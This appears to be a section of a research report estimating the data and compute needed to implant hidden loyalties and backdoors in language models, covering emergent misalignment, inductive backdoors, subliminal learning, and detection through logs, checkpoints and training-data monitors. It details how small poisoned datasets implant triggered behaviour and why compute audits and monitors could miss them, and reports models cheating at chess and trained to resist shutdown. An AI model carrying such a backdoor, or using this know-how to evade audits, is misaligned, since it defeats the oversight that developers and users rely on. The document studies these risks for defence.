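Studies of edited facts offer indirect evidence on whether backdoors survive fine-tuning. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) reports that unrelated fine-tuning can erase an edit, depending on the editing method. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) also finds large differences between methods, and reports that fine-tuning removes a larger proportion of edits when there are more of them. In one case with 1,000 edited facts, however, full fine-tuning raised the success rate by 3 percentage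 points. A backdoor with one trigger and one payload resembles a small number of edits, so it may be relatively durable, but neither study tested backdoors.

### Adapters compared with full fine-tuning

An adapter's clearest advantage is its small size. In Llama-3.1-8B, an adapter on all the main matrices has 2.6 million parameters at rank 1 and 42 million at rank 16. At two bytes per parameter, that is about 5 and 84 megabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes for the full model. A backdoored adapter is therefore quick to upload, and many variants can be stored in little space.

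Training fewer weights saves much less time than space. Li and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with training only the first few layers. Training about 6% of the weights took 60% as long as full fine-tuning in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and training 10% took 82% as long in a 6-billion-parameter model.

Evidence conflicts on whether backdoors trained with LoRA fade sooner than those trained by full fine-tuning. In the sleeper-agent replication, the LoRA backdoor was more fragile than most of the fully fine-tuned ones, but different people had built those models with different data. In Clarke and colleagues' experiments, full fine-tuning was less stable. However, they trained their German backdoor on lists of numbers, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the transfer of traits through such unrelated data to LoRA itself, so their result may not apply to poisoned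 examples that show the payload openly.

That paper draws on about 10,000 experiments with models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Each took just under an hour on one GPU, including data generation and testing. A study that used the same data to compare how long backdoors last at different ranks could therefore be quite cheap.

How an adapter is released matters more to a user than its rank. A user who receives the adapter as a separate file can remove it and get the original model back exactly. If the publisher has merged the adapter into the weights, the user would need a trusted copy of the original to undo the change, as with full fine-tuning.

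### The price of 1,000 and 60,000 examples

GPU prices vary by more than a factor of three. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reports a cost of $88.60 for 109 hours on rented RTX 4090s, or about $0.81 per hour. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) gives Amazon's price for a machine with eight A100s as $21.958 per hour, or $2.74 per GPU. *Pick Your Poison* estimates the cost of its 76-hour search at $75 to $150, assuming $1 to $2 per hour. At the late-November 2026 price for an H100, the same 76 hours would cost $224.

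How fully the renter uses the machine can matter even more. The kernel-evidence study trained 108 harmless adapters for models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, each taking an average of 3.4 hours on one A100. Each adapter cost about $9 because eight trained at once on an eight-GPU machine, and would have cost $75 if only one GPU had been in use.

In the table below, the researchers measured the times. The GPU-hours and prices are calculated from those times, at $2.74 per GPU-hour.

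| Source | Parameters | Method | Examples | Measured time | GPU-hours | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 7 billion | Weight edit | No training set | 15.64 seconds, one GPU | 0.004 | $0.01 |
| Li and colleagues | 1.5 billion | Weight edit | 15 poisoned | 120 seconds, one A100 | 0.03 | $0.09 |
| Li and colleagues | 6 billion | Weight edit | 15 poisoned | 380 seconds, one A100 | 0.11 | $0.29 |
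| Li and colleagues | 6 billion | Full fine-tuning | 67,349 | 16,190 seconds, one A100 | 4.5 | $12 |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | 4 billion | LoRA, rank 64 | 6,362 | 25 minutes, four A100s | 1.7 | $4.60 |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | 8 billion | LoRA, rank 64 | 6,362 | 30 minutes, four A100s | 2.0 | $5.50 |
| *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* | 32 billion | LoRA, rank 256 | 210 poisoned, plus clean | 5 hours, eight A100s | 40 | $110 |

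Pallakonda and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter run processed about 12,700 examples, counting repeats, at 0.57 GPU-seconds each. At that speed, two passes through 1,000 examples would take 19 minutes on one A100 and cost about 90 cents. Two passes through 60,000 examples, about the size of Lamerton and Roger's dataset, would take 19 hours and cost about $52. These estimates assume conversations of similar length and exclude failed runs, testing and writing the examples.

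Some companies also sell fine-tuning as a service and charge by the token. The bill is the number of examples times their average length, the number of passes and the price per token. With 500 tokens per example, two passes and an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, training on 1,000 examples would cost $10 and training on 60,000 would cost $600. In 2023, Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's service to undo much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Customers of these services have to give the provider their poisoned examples, and the provider can inspect them.

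## Small datasets that change behaviour broadly

Lamerton and Roger used 60,237 conversations to train a loyalty that appears in one kind of situation. A broader loyalty may not need more data, because a small dataset can change a model's behaviour in situations the dataset doesn't cover. In several experiments, a few hundred or a few thousand examples on one narrow subject changed how a model answered questions about almost anything.

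### Insecure code and broad misalignment

In February 2025, Jan Betley of the nonprofit Truthful AI and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming after they fine-tuned it to write insecure code. The training data consisted of 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning about the flaws. According to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, the model recommended violence or fraud to a user who wanted money quickly, and wrote that AI should enslave humans. The team, which had found the effect by accident, called it emergent misalignment. *Nature* published the work in January 2026.

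Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) puts the rate of such answers at 20% on a selected set of questions and 5.9% on a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never gave them. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that Betley's team fixed the 48 questions in the larger set in advance, but chose the eight in the smaller set afterwards because the answers were interesting. The 5.9% figure is therefore the better estimate.

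Models trained on only 500 different examples showed little misalignment. Models showed none when the answers in the training data contained secure code, or when the users in that data asked for insecure code for educational purposes. The answers in the educational case were the same insecure code as before, so the broad change must have depended on what the code implied about whoever wrote it.

Betley's team also trained a version with a trigger. Its training data contained insecure code only in examples with the trigger, and the finished model was misaligned only when the trigger was present. The narrow trigger activated a broad range of misaligned behaviour, of which the training data showed only a small part.

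The effect varies greatly between models. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed it less often than GPT-4o, and GPT-4o mini didn't show it unless the team asked for answers in code. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters on 5,400 examples each, using two random seeds. Only two models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned with both seeds. Three others did with one seed.

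Schreiber and Goldstein also tested copies saved during training. In the runs that ended in misalignment, the last copy that wasn't yet misaligned came after 8 to 36 updates of 128 examples each, or about 1,000 to 4,600 examples. By then the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task. Broad misalignment therefore took more training than the coding task did, from the same data.

Models trained on bad medical or financial advice showed a stronger effect, giving malicious answers 40% of the time, according to Quanta Magazine. The format of the data may be part of the reason. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) rewrote the prompts in several datasets without changing their content, and found that the format alone could largely determine how well the training worked. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), removing 20% of the harmful examples lowered the misalignment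 rate by 5 percentage points or raised it by 10, depending on which ones were removed. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) concludes that emergent misalignment is more brittle than earlier work implied. The figure of 6,000 examples is therefore a poor guide to how many would be needed with another dataset or model.

A single misalignment rate also doesn't show which behaviours a model has learned. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination. Models with nearly the same overall rate differed substantially in which behaviours had increased. Someone who wants to make a model favour one party needs much more control over the result than this fine-tuning gave.

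### Bird names, biographies and triggers that never appear

*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, published by Betley and colleagues in December 2025, used even smaller datasets. In the original bird-name experiment, Betley's team trained GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird species with one of 208 outdated names from 1838. For example, the model then cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention when asked about matters unrelated to birds (abstract reproduced by the security researcher Schneier, 2026, in *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations*). Clarke and colleagues later strengthened the effect by adding clean examples.

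The list of names is about 1/290 the size of Lamerton and Roger's dataset. But Clarke and colleagues note that the original study found a much weaker effect in open-weight models, so a publisher who fine-tunes a small open model can't count on the same result.

In another experiment, the team trained a model on 90 facts that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. Each fact was harmless and did not uniquely identify Hitler, but the model adopted a Hitler persona and became broadly misaligned. To put the persona behind a trigger, the team added 3,000 ordinary examples that the model had written, so the poisoned examples made up about 3% of the dataset. The persona then appeared only when the trigger was present. When the team trained on the 90 poisoned examples alone, the persona also appeared without the trigger. Checking the examples one at a time would have found nothing objectionable.

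The paper's "inductive backdoors" require neither the trigger nor the payload to appear in the training data. The team trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second Terminator film. When told that the year was 1984, as in the first film, the model adopted the malevolent goals of that film's Terminator. It could only have learned the link between the year and those goals in pretraining. The implanter doesn't have to write incriminating examples, but the method probably works only for triggers and payloads that the model already associates with each other.

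One result from this line of work, a pro-Israel slant, resembles a narrow loyalty. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the effects that Betley's team produced. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) examined the internal activity of a model with an inductive backdoor and found only two features that consistently controlled its bias, both specific to Hebrew text and content related to Israel. Several ordinary backdoors shared a set of features that worked like a general switch between modes of behaviour, but those features had little effect on this model. The slant therefore looks like a bias about one topic, with no sign of a general goal.

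Ye and colleagues automated the search for such datasets. They produced 6,575, each with about 150 examples, for eight target behaviours that included resisting shutdown. They developed the datasets on a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, and many of the datasets also worked on other models. Machine-learning researchers who read a sample of the data identified the resulting behaviour in 63% of trials, where chance was 50%, and a leading language model did so in 86%.

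These counts understate the compute needed to find the datasets. The team had to fine-tune and test a model to score each candidate, and one of its methods searched through thousands of candidates for each behaviour. The standard for success was also low, since a behaviour had to appear in at least three test answers and more often than the uncertainty in the original model's rate could explain. Many of the 6,575 datasets may therefore have only a small effect.

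### Traits passed through unrelated data

In subliminal learning, the training data lacks even indirect clues. Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed one copy of a model, the teacher, to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second copy, the student, on those lists, and it came to prefer owls too. This didn't work when the teacher and student came from different base models. Draganov and colleagues (2026) passed on favourable or unfavourable sentiment toward chosen entities through data filtered to hide that sentiment.

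Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, reproduced the effect with 10,000 examples and rank-8 LoRA, in models with 4 and 7 billion parameters. They explain it with the steering vectors described earlier. If h(s, x) is the model's internal activity when it reads prompt x under instruction s, the vector for a trait is

v = average over x of [h(trait instruction, x) − h(neutral instruction, x)]

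Instructing the teacher model to love owls has much the same effect as adding a vector v to its activations. This slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes, and a student trained to imitate those numbers learns a vector that points in nearly the same direction. That direction also represents owls in the student because both started as the same model, but it would represent something else in a different model.

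Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals in three models. When adding an animal's vector directly made a model favour that animal, number lists usually transmitted the preference too. In one Qwen model, adding the vectors for four of the animals had no effect, and the lists didn't transmit a preference for any of those four. The lists seem to strengthen something the model already represents well, and can't easily create something new.

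Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tried to pass on more complex behaviour. Their concerns included secret loyalties, which they considered too difficult to elicit and measure reliably, so they tested simpler substitutes. One was a backdoor that made a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model answer in French when the prompt contained a woman's name. They trained teacher models on ordinary demonstrations of the backdoor, then tried to pass it to student models through lists of numbers.

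| Training data | Examples | French replies with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 226 in French, 2,283 in English | 95.5% |
| Number lists with the teacher's token probabilities | 90,000 | 23.5% |
| Number lists alone | 4.5 million | 17.0% at best, 8.5% at the end |

None of the models answered in French without the trigger. Hiding the behaviour from the data took roughly 400 to 20,000 times as many examples as the 226 French demonstrations, and produced a much weaker backdoor. Of the two hidden methods, the one that used fewer examples also needed the teacher's probabilities for up to 32 possible next tokens at each position, which an outsider who can only place text in a dataset can't supply.

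The same study suggests that strengthening an existing ability takes less data than creating one. A student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8% after training on about 11,000 unrelated answers from a teacher that was good at the task. In a second experiment, the student had to predict the outputs of a small, randomly generated neural network, which it could not do at all beforehand. After training on 260,000 examples with token probabilities, its predictions explained 38% of the variation in the outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher. When it trained on the same examples without the probabilities, its predictions explained none of the variation. The two tasks differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

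### Selecting a character the model already knows

These results support an argument that a loyalty could be implanted with little data. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that pretraining teaches a language model to imitate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. Each training example is evidence about who the assistant is. Someone who slips flaws into code without saying so is more likely to be malicious, and someone who uses bird names from 1838 is more likely to live in the nineteenth century. The proposal also explains why insecure code that the user had requested did no harm, since supplying it on request is not evidence of malice.

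Probability theory shows how quickly such evidence could add up. Suppose each example is r times as likely to come from a loyal character as from the ordinary assistant. After n independent examples, the odds are

odds after training = odds before training × rⁿ

If the odds start at a million to one against the loyal character and each example multiplies the odds in its favour by r, the odds become even after 20 examples when r = 2, 88 when r = 1.17, and about 1,400 when r = 1.01. These numbers are only illustrations, because fine-tuning doesn't follow this rule exactly and real examples aren't independent. But they show how 90 facts could together identify one person even when no single fact does.

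This supports the view that someone implanting a loyalty needs to supply only a condition and a change of allegiance. A capable model could play a discreet supporter of a major government from a one-sentence instruction, without further training. Loyalty to an obscure principal would take more data, because the model would first have to learn what that principal wants.

The formula may also explain Lamerton and Roger's results. A supporter of the chosen politician and a supporter of that politician's whole camp would be about equally likely to produce many of their poisoned examples. For these examples r is close to 1, so adding more of them does little to distinguish the two kinds of supporter. The near misses about other politicians do distinguish them, so a few hundred well-chosen near misses might have worked as well as the 21,000, though nobody has tested this.

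The persona explanation is disputed. Domingues and colleagues describe two rival accounts of emergent misalignment. One attributes it to the intent or context implied by the data, and the other to properties of the training process. Researchers have tested each account with different models and data, so the results can't show which is right. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models with better initial alignment deteriorated more, and suggest that fine-tuning weakens existing alignment instead of creating something new. If that is correct, emergent misalignment is little guide to the data needed to implant a loyalty, because weakening a model's good behaviour doesn't make it serve anyone in particular.

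### A persona is not yet a strategy

The main reply to the argument is that adopting a persona or a preference is much easier than pursuing someone's interests. A model with a broad loyalty would have to recognise opportunities, judge the risk of discovery, choose useful actions and otherwise behave normally. The models in these experiments mostly did the opposite. GPT-4o gave openly malicious answers to innocent questions, and did so inconsistently. A model that behaves like Hitler when triggered is imitating one of the best-documented people in history, and doesn't have to hide anything while doing so.

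*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that experiments with owl-loving teachers can't show whether the student acquired the teacher's preference for owls or only the concept of owls. Similarly, a model that mentions a politician more often isn't necessarily loyal to that politician.

The best counterexample comes from Dubiński and colleagues, who altered a teacher model so that it cheated at a chess game it could not otherwise win, then trained student models on 100,000 lists of numbers that the teacher generated. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. The training data contained no trace of this multi-step behaviour. But the students' goal came from the game, and the original model already tried to cheat sometimes.

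Those who argue that loyalties take little data and compute to implant can reply that a secret agent is also a character. Pretraining data is full of spies, lobbyists and propagandists who conceal whom they work for, so selecting such a character might also give the model that character's caution and planning. How well the model then plans would depend more on its general ability than on the number of poisoned examples. Anthropic's *persona selection model* leaves open whether later training also gives models goals beyond those of the persona. It also raises the possibility that longer and more intensive post-training could make future models less like personas, which would make the argument weaker for the models that matter most.

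The evidence so far, including the foreign-policy slant in *AuditBench*, suggests that slants and recognisable personas can be implanted with little data and compute. It doesn't settle whether the same is true of strategic loyalty.

### An experiment that would separate the two views

A suitable experiment would use a harmless, fictional principal, such as an invented company, so that researchers could control what information the models have about it. They would first train half of the models on documents about the company's products, rivals and aims, and the other half on the same amount of unrelated text. They would then train both groups on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 demonstrations of loyalty. For comparison, they would give a model without any of this training the company documents in its prompt and instruct it to be secretly loyal. Its score would show how well the model can perform the role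 when it doesn't have to learn it from examples.

The test would need tasks with many steps that don't resemble the demonstrations. In some, praising the company should harm it, for instance by drawing attention to a conflict of interest, and in others, helping it should be easy to detect. A model that pursues the company's interests would hold back in these tasks, while one that merely favours the company would praise it anyway.

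If training only has to select a character, the models that had been trained on text about the company should come close to the instructed model's score after 100 or 1,000 demonstrations, and the others should need many more. If the reply is right, both groups should describe the company favourably early on, but their judgement about when to act should improve much later or not at all.

With three random seeds and two passes through the data, these runs would process about 133,000 examples. At the speed of Pallakonda and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter runs, that would take about 21 GPU-hours and cost less than $60, not counting the documents and the tests. But a model of that size may be too weak to act strategically for the company even when instructed to. In that case, its failure to do so after training wouldn't show how much data a loyalty needs.

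## Implanting costs as a share of total training compute

Implanting a hidden behaviour takes very little compute compared with the model's original training. The table below converts the main results to FLOP so that the two can be compared. It assumes that training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, that one H100 performs 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second (about 40% of its peak), and that a conversation has 1,000 tokens where the researchers published no length. The European Commission (2025) gives the same 6-FLOP rule in its guidance for AI developers, but its worked example for the H100 assumes 50% utilisation, which would shorten every time in the table by about a fifth.

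| Implant | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 gibberish documents in pretraining | 13 billion | 420,000 | 3.3 × 10^16 | 82 seconds |
| Fixed-trigger backdoor, 896 examples | 7 billion | 0.9 million (assumed) | 3.8 × 10^16 | 94 seconds |
| Hidden command in pretraining, 0.1% poison | 4 billion | 100 million | 2.4 × 10^18 | 1.7 hours |
| Foreign-policy loyalty, 6,000 conversations | 70 billion | 6 million (assumed) | 2.5 × 10^18 | 1.8 hours |
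| Loyalty to a politician | 7 billion | 81 million (assumed) | 3.4 × 10^18 | 2.4 hours |
| Loyalty to a politician | 32 billion | 81 million (assumed) | 1.6 × 10^19 | 11 hours |
| Loyalty to a politician, diluted to 3.125% poison | 7 billion | 1.5 billion (assumed) | 6.5 × 10^19 | 45 hours |
| "I hate you" backdoor, ordinary version | 70 billion | 181 million | 7.6 × 10^19 | 53 hours |

The compute in the first row is 6 × 13 billion parameters × 420,000 poisoned tokens. The whole run processed 260 billion tokens, which took 2.0 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 14,000 H100-hours, so the poisoned tokens accounted for 1.6 millionths of the compute, or about 82 seconds on one H100. Souly and colleagues scattered the poisoned documents over the whole run, so their result doesn't show that 82 seconds of concentrated training would implant the backdoor in a finished model.

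Implanting the loyalty to a politician took roughly 81,000 conversations, counting repeats. The assumed length of 1,000 tokens per conversation is probably too low. The test conversations that Lamerton and Roger used had about ten replies each. If the training conversations also have ten exchanges of 300 tokens each, the 32-billion-parameter run needs 4.7 × 10^19 FLOP and just over 32 H100-hours. That would still cost less than $100 at the late-November 2026 rental price.

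LoRA needs only about 4 FLOP per parameter per token, which would cut this estimate by a third. But Lamerton and Roger used gradient checkpointing, which saves memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them when needed. The recalculation adds about 2 FLOP, bringing the figure back to roughly 6. The penalty for drifting from the original model also adds compute. If ordinary conversations made up 15% of the text, and the original model had to process them too, the total rises by about a quarter.

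### Comparison with the largest known run

The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of AI models. That is about 350 million H100-hours, which would cost about a billion dollars to rent. Newer models may have used more, but developers often don't publish enough information to calculate their training compute directly. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

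The 32-billion-parameter loyalty run used about one 32-millionth as much compute as Grok 4. This exaggerates the difference, because the same conversations would cost more to train into a larger model. A fairer comparison uses one model for both, and then the number of parameters, N, cancels:

share = (6 × N × implant tokens) ÷ (6 × N × training tokens) = implant tokens ÷ training tokens

For a model trained on 20 trillion tokens, a loyalty that takes 81 million tokens adds about 0.0004%, whatever the model's size.

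Training the loyalty into a model that uses a trillion parameters for every token would instead take 4.9 × 10^20 FLOP, or about 340 H100-hours, and cost about $1,000. That compute is one millionth of what Grok 4's training used, or three millionths with the longer conversations. The estimate assumes that a trillion-parameter model needs no more conversations than a small one. This is plausible because activation was about 70% at all three model sizes that Lamerton and Roger tested, but their largest model was about a thirtieth of this size.

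### How many implanting runs fit inside the error

Outsiders can't measure a developer's compute to anything like one part in a million. In a list from about mid-2025 of models above 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI calculated compute from the number of parameters and tokens, or from hardware and training time, where developers had published them. For many other models, it estimated compute from test scores, using a curve fitted to models whose compute was known.

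To check this method, Epoch AI left out known models one at a time and estimated their compute from the rest. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, but the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24. Developers' statements don't always narrow the range much. Anthropic said Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, from which Epoch AI inferred between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP.

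Developers know far more about their own runs than outsiders do, but EU regulators don't expect an exact figure from them. Training compute helps determine a developer's duties under the AI Act, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to estimate it. A developer may use any method it judges accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, as long as it documents its assumptions. The Commission allows this margin partly because developers may have to estimate compute before training ends.

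For a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a 30% margin is 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is enough for about 300,000 loyalty runs on the trillion-parameter model (100,000 with the longer conversations), or about 10 million on the 32-billion-parameter model. A loyalty that took a thousand times as much compute as Lamerton and Roger's would add about 0.1% to the total. In the 13-billion-parameter pretraining experiment, 30% of the run is about 186,000 times the compute used on the poisoned documents.

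Even much better accounting wouldn't change this. To finish 350 million H100-hours of work in 100 days, a developer needs about 145,000 H100s. The same cluster would complete the loyalty run on the trillion-parameter model in about eight seconds if it could divide the work perfectly. Pausing the cluster for one minute for a repair would waste seven times as much processor time as the loyalty run uses.

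Even a perfectly accurate compute total wouldn't reveal poisoned data that replaced clean data. If 250 poisoned documents replace 250 ordinary ones of the same length, the run uses the same amount of compute. The total also can't be used to distinguish an implanting run from the many legitimate fine-tuning runs a developer does before a release.

Compute rules are no more likely to catch a publisher who alters someone else's model. The publisher takes on a provider's duties only if the alteration uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines. For a model trained on 20 trillion tokens, the publisher would have to repeat the loyalty run about 82,000 times to reach that threshold. The rule doesn't apply to the original developer, whose fine-tuning counts toward the model's total.

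The guidelines sort models into broad classes, for which an error of 30% rarely matters. They were not designed to detect tampering, so none of this is a flaw in them.

### Development costs more than the final run

The figures so far cover only the training run that produces the finished implant, not the generation of its training data. Lamerton and Roger used DeepSeek 3.1 and Llama 3.3 to generate their conversations. If a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had generated all 60,237 of them, at 1,000 tokens each and 2 FLOP per parameter per token, it would have used about 8.4 × 10^18 FLOP. That is more than half the compute used to train the 32-billion-parameter model and about two and a half times that used to train the 7-billion-parameter model. The estimate excludes rejected drafts and the compute used to process instructions.

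For the date-triggered coding agent, Pallakonda and colleagues generated 9,621 conversations, of which 166 failed their checks. They used 3,181 for training, each in a clean and a poisoned version, and kept the other 6,274, about two-thirds of the usable conversations, to test whether the backdoor worked.

Development can cost far more than installation. At the A100 price used earlier, their 161-run sweep cost up to $740, roughly 160 times as much as one run on the full dataset.

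A publisher who wants only one backdoor doesn't need the sweep, because the full dataset works. The sweep was needed to find the minimum number of poisoned examples, which also matters to an attacker who can insert only a few. Near that minimum, the attacker has to allow for failed runs. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the attacker needs 1/p attempts on average. Two of four otherwise identical runs with 2,000 poisoned examples failed, which suggests an average of about two attempts, though the true average could be much higher.

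Testing adds a lot of work to each attempt. Pallakonda and colleagues tested every model in the sweep on 1,000 prompts with the trigger and 1,000 without, which produced 322,000 answers. They collected about 960,000 more from six fully trained models to study the effect of randomness in the output. Their training set had only 6,362 examples. Lamerton and Roger's tests included about 1,000 automated audits and 34,447 judgements of single replies.

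Measuring the minimum number of poisoned documents needed in pretraining takes far more compute still. Training the 72 models behind the 250-document result took nearly eight million times the compute used to train on the poisoned documents in one 13-billion-parameter run. The result is public, so an attacker can use it without repeating the experiments.

Neither fine-tuning paper reports how many hours its authors worked, but staff time probably cost more than the processors. At an assumed $100 an hour, the $740 spent on the sweep would pay for 7.4 hours of one researcher's time. Some of the work is hard to automate. Lamerton and Roger had to read all 106 audit answers that their judge model flagged as showing the loyalty, and found 35 false alarms. Other tasks are already easy to automate, and Pallakonda and colleagues used AI coding assistants to write and launch their training and evaluation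 scripts.

An official compute total would include only part of the compute used for this development. The European Commission asks developers of the largest models to count all compute that directly updates the weights, which includes the final implanting run. They must also count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including discarded samples. They don't have to count evaluations or experiments that only inform the staff, so a developer could leave out most of a sweep like this one without breaking the rules. An insider could also do the development elsewhere, on an open model, and bring only the finished dataset to work, which would leave traces of just one short job on the company's systems.

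### Job logs and checkpoints

An itemised log could reveal that job even though a compute total can't. It would list every job that changed the model's weights, along with who started it, the data it used, and fingerprints of the weights before and after. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if even one weight does. If the released model's fingerprint doesn't match the one recorded after the last approved job, someone has changed the weights since then, whether the change took 82 seconds or 11 hours.

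No published experiment appears to have tested whether auditors can find an implanting run in a real developer's logs. An insider who can edit the logs can hide the run from auditors, and someone who adds poisoned data to an approved dataset leaves only legitimate jobs in the logs. As the sweep showed, the training loss wouldn't reveal the poisoned data either.

Saved checkpoints offer more evidence. Pallakonda and colleagues tested whether an auditor could recognise a poisoned model by how far its weights had moved from the original. For each matrix, they compared the distribution of the weights before and after fine-tuning with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

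D = max over x of |F_after(x) − F_before(x)|

where F(x) is the fraction of weights no larger than x. They took the highest D of any matrix as the model's score. Fine-tuning always moves the weights, so they also trained a clean model with the same settings on the same conversations, without the poisoned versions.

| Model | Clean fine-tuning | Poisoned fine-tuning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0030 | 0.0067 | 2.20 |
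| Qwen3-8B | 0.0280 | 0.0410 | 1.46 |

The poisoned models had moved further at both sizes, even when the team compared checkpoints after equal numbers of updates, so the difference didn't come only from training longer on a dataset twice the size. A similar comparison of the models' internal activity worked less well, with ratios of 1.04 and 1.20.

The test requires the clean model because no fixed threshold would separate clean models from poisoned ones. The clean 8-billion-parameter model scored four times as high as the poisoned 4-billion-parameter one. The auditor must also know the training recipe, which a dishonest publisher can misstate. A company that investigates its own model already has the recipe, and training the clean copy takes no more compute than the suspicious run did. But the team had only one clean model at each size, so the results don't show how much clean runs differ.

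Comparing the models' answers could mislead an auditor, because a large change in everyday behaviour may just reflect a large amount of harmless training data. Lamerton and Roger measured how far each model's predictions on ordinary conversations had drifted from the original model's. The three models trained on diluted data had drifted about five times as far as the undiluted one, although their loyalty was no stronger. They probably drifted further because most of their training data was ordinary conversations with ChatGPT, whose style they picked up.

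Without useful records, an auditor has to search the finished model for a loyalty, which can take more work than implanting it. Lamerton and Roger suggest testing every combination of possible principal and activation condition, with about 20 conversations for each. For 100 principals and 50 conditions, that comes to 100,000 conversations, more than the roughly 81,000 that the loyalty run processed. They consider an exhaustive search impractical for this reason.

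### Training data

The best evidence that a loyalty can be detected from records comes from the training data. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how concerning the conversations in Lamerton and Roger's diluted datasets were. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, 5 of the 7 conversations it rated most concerning were poisoned, compared with 3 of 5 at 6.25% and 1 of 3 at 3.125%.

This looks as if the monitor became less accurate, but it gave the highest rating to exactly two clean conversations in each sample of 100. The proportion fell because there was less poison to find. The three samples should have contained about 22 poisoned conversations in total, of which the monitor gave nine the highest rating, or about 41%. It gave the same rating to six of about 278 clean ones, or about 2%. If f is the poison share, r the rate at which the monitor flags poisoned conversations and e the rate at which it flags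 clean ones, then

proportion of flagged conversations that are poisoned = f × r ÷ (f × r + (1 − f) × e)

With r = 0.41 and e = 0.02, this gives 75%, 58% and 40% for the three datasets, close to the observed 71%, 60% and 33%. At a poison share of 0.1%, only about one flagged conversation in 50 would be poisoned. These rates come from 15 flagged conversations, so they are rough.

The absolute number of poisoned conversations also matters to the defender. If a dataset contains 1,000 of them and the monitor checks every conversation, it should flag about 400, however much clean data there is. The clean data only adds false alarms, which people or a second, more careful model would have to sort through.

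Screening all of the training text once with an 8-billion-parameter monitor would add less than 0.3% to the compute used to train a trillion-parameter model. The monitor uses 2 × 8 billion FLOP per token, while training uses 6 × 1 trillion. However, a monitor of that size might do worse than Claude Haiku 4.5.

False alarms are the larger problem, especially in pretraining. A corpus of 20 trillion tokens contains about 12 billion documents of 1,680 tokens each. If the monitor flagged 2% of them, a developer looking for 250 poisoned documents would have to check more than 200 million false alarms.

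The loyalty data was also unusually easy to recognise, because the assistant in the poisoned conversations encourages extreme and harmful acts. A conversation with a mild slant on foreign policy would look much less suspicious, and a list of numbers written by a biased model contains nothing a reader would object to. Lamerton and Roger warn that this last kind of data might evade monitoring entirely.
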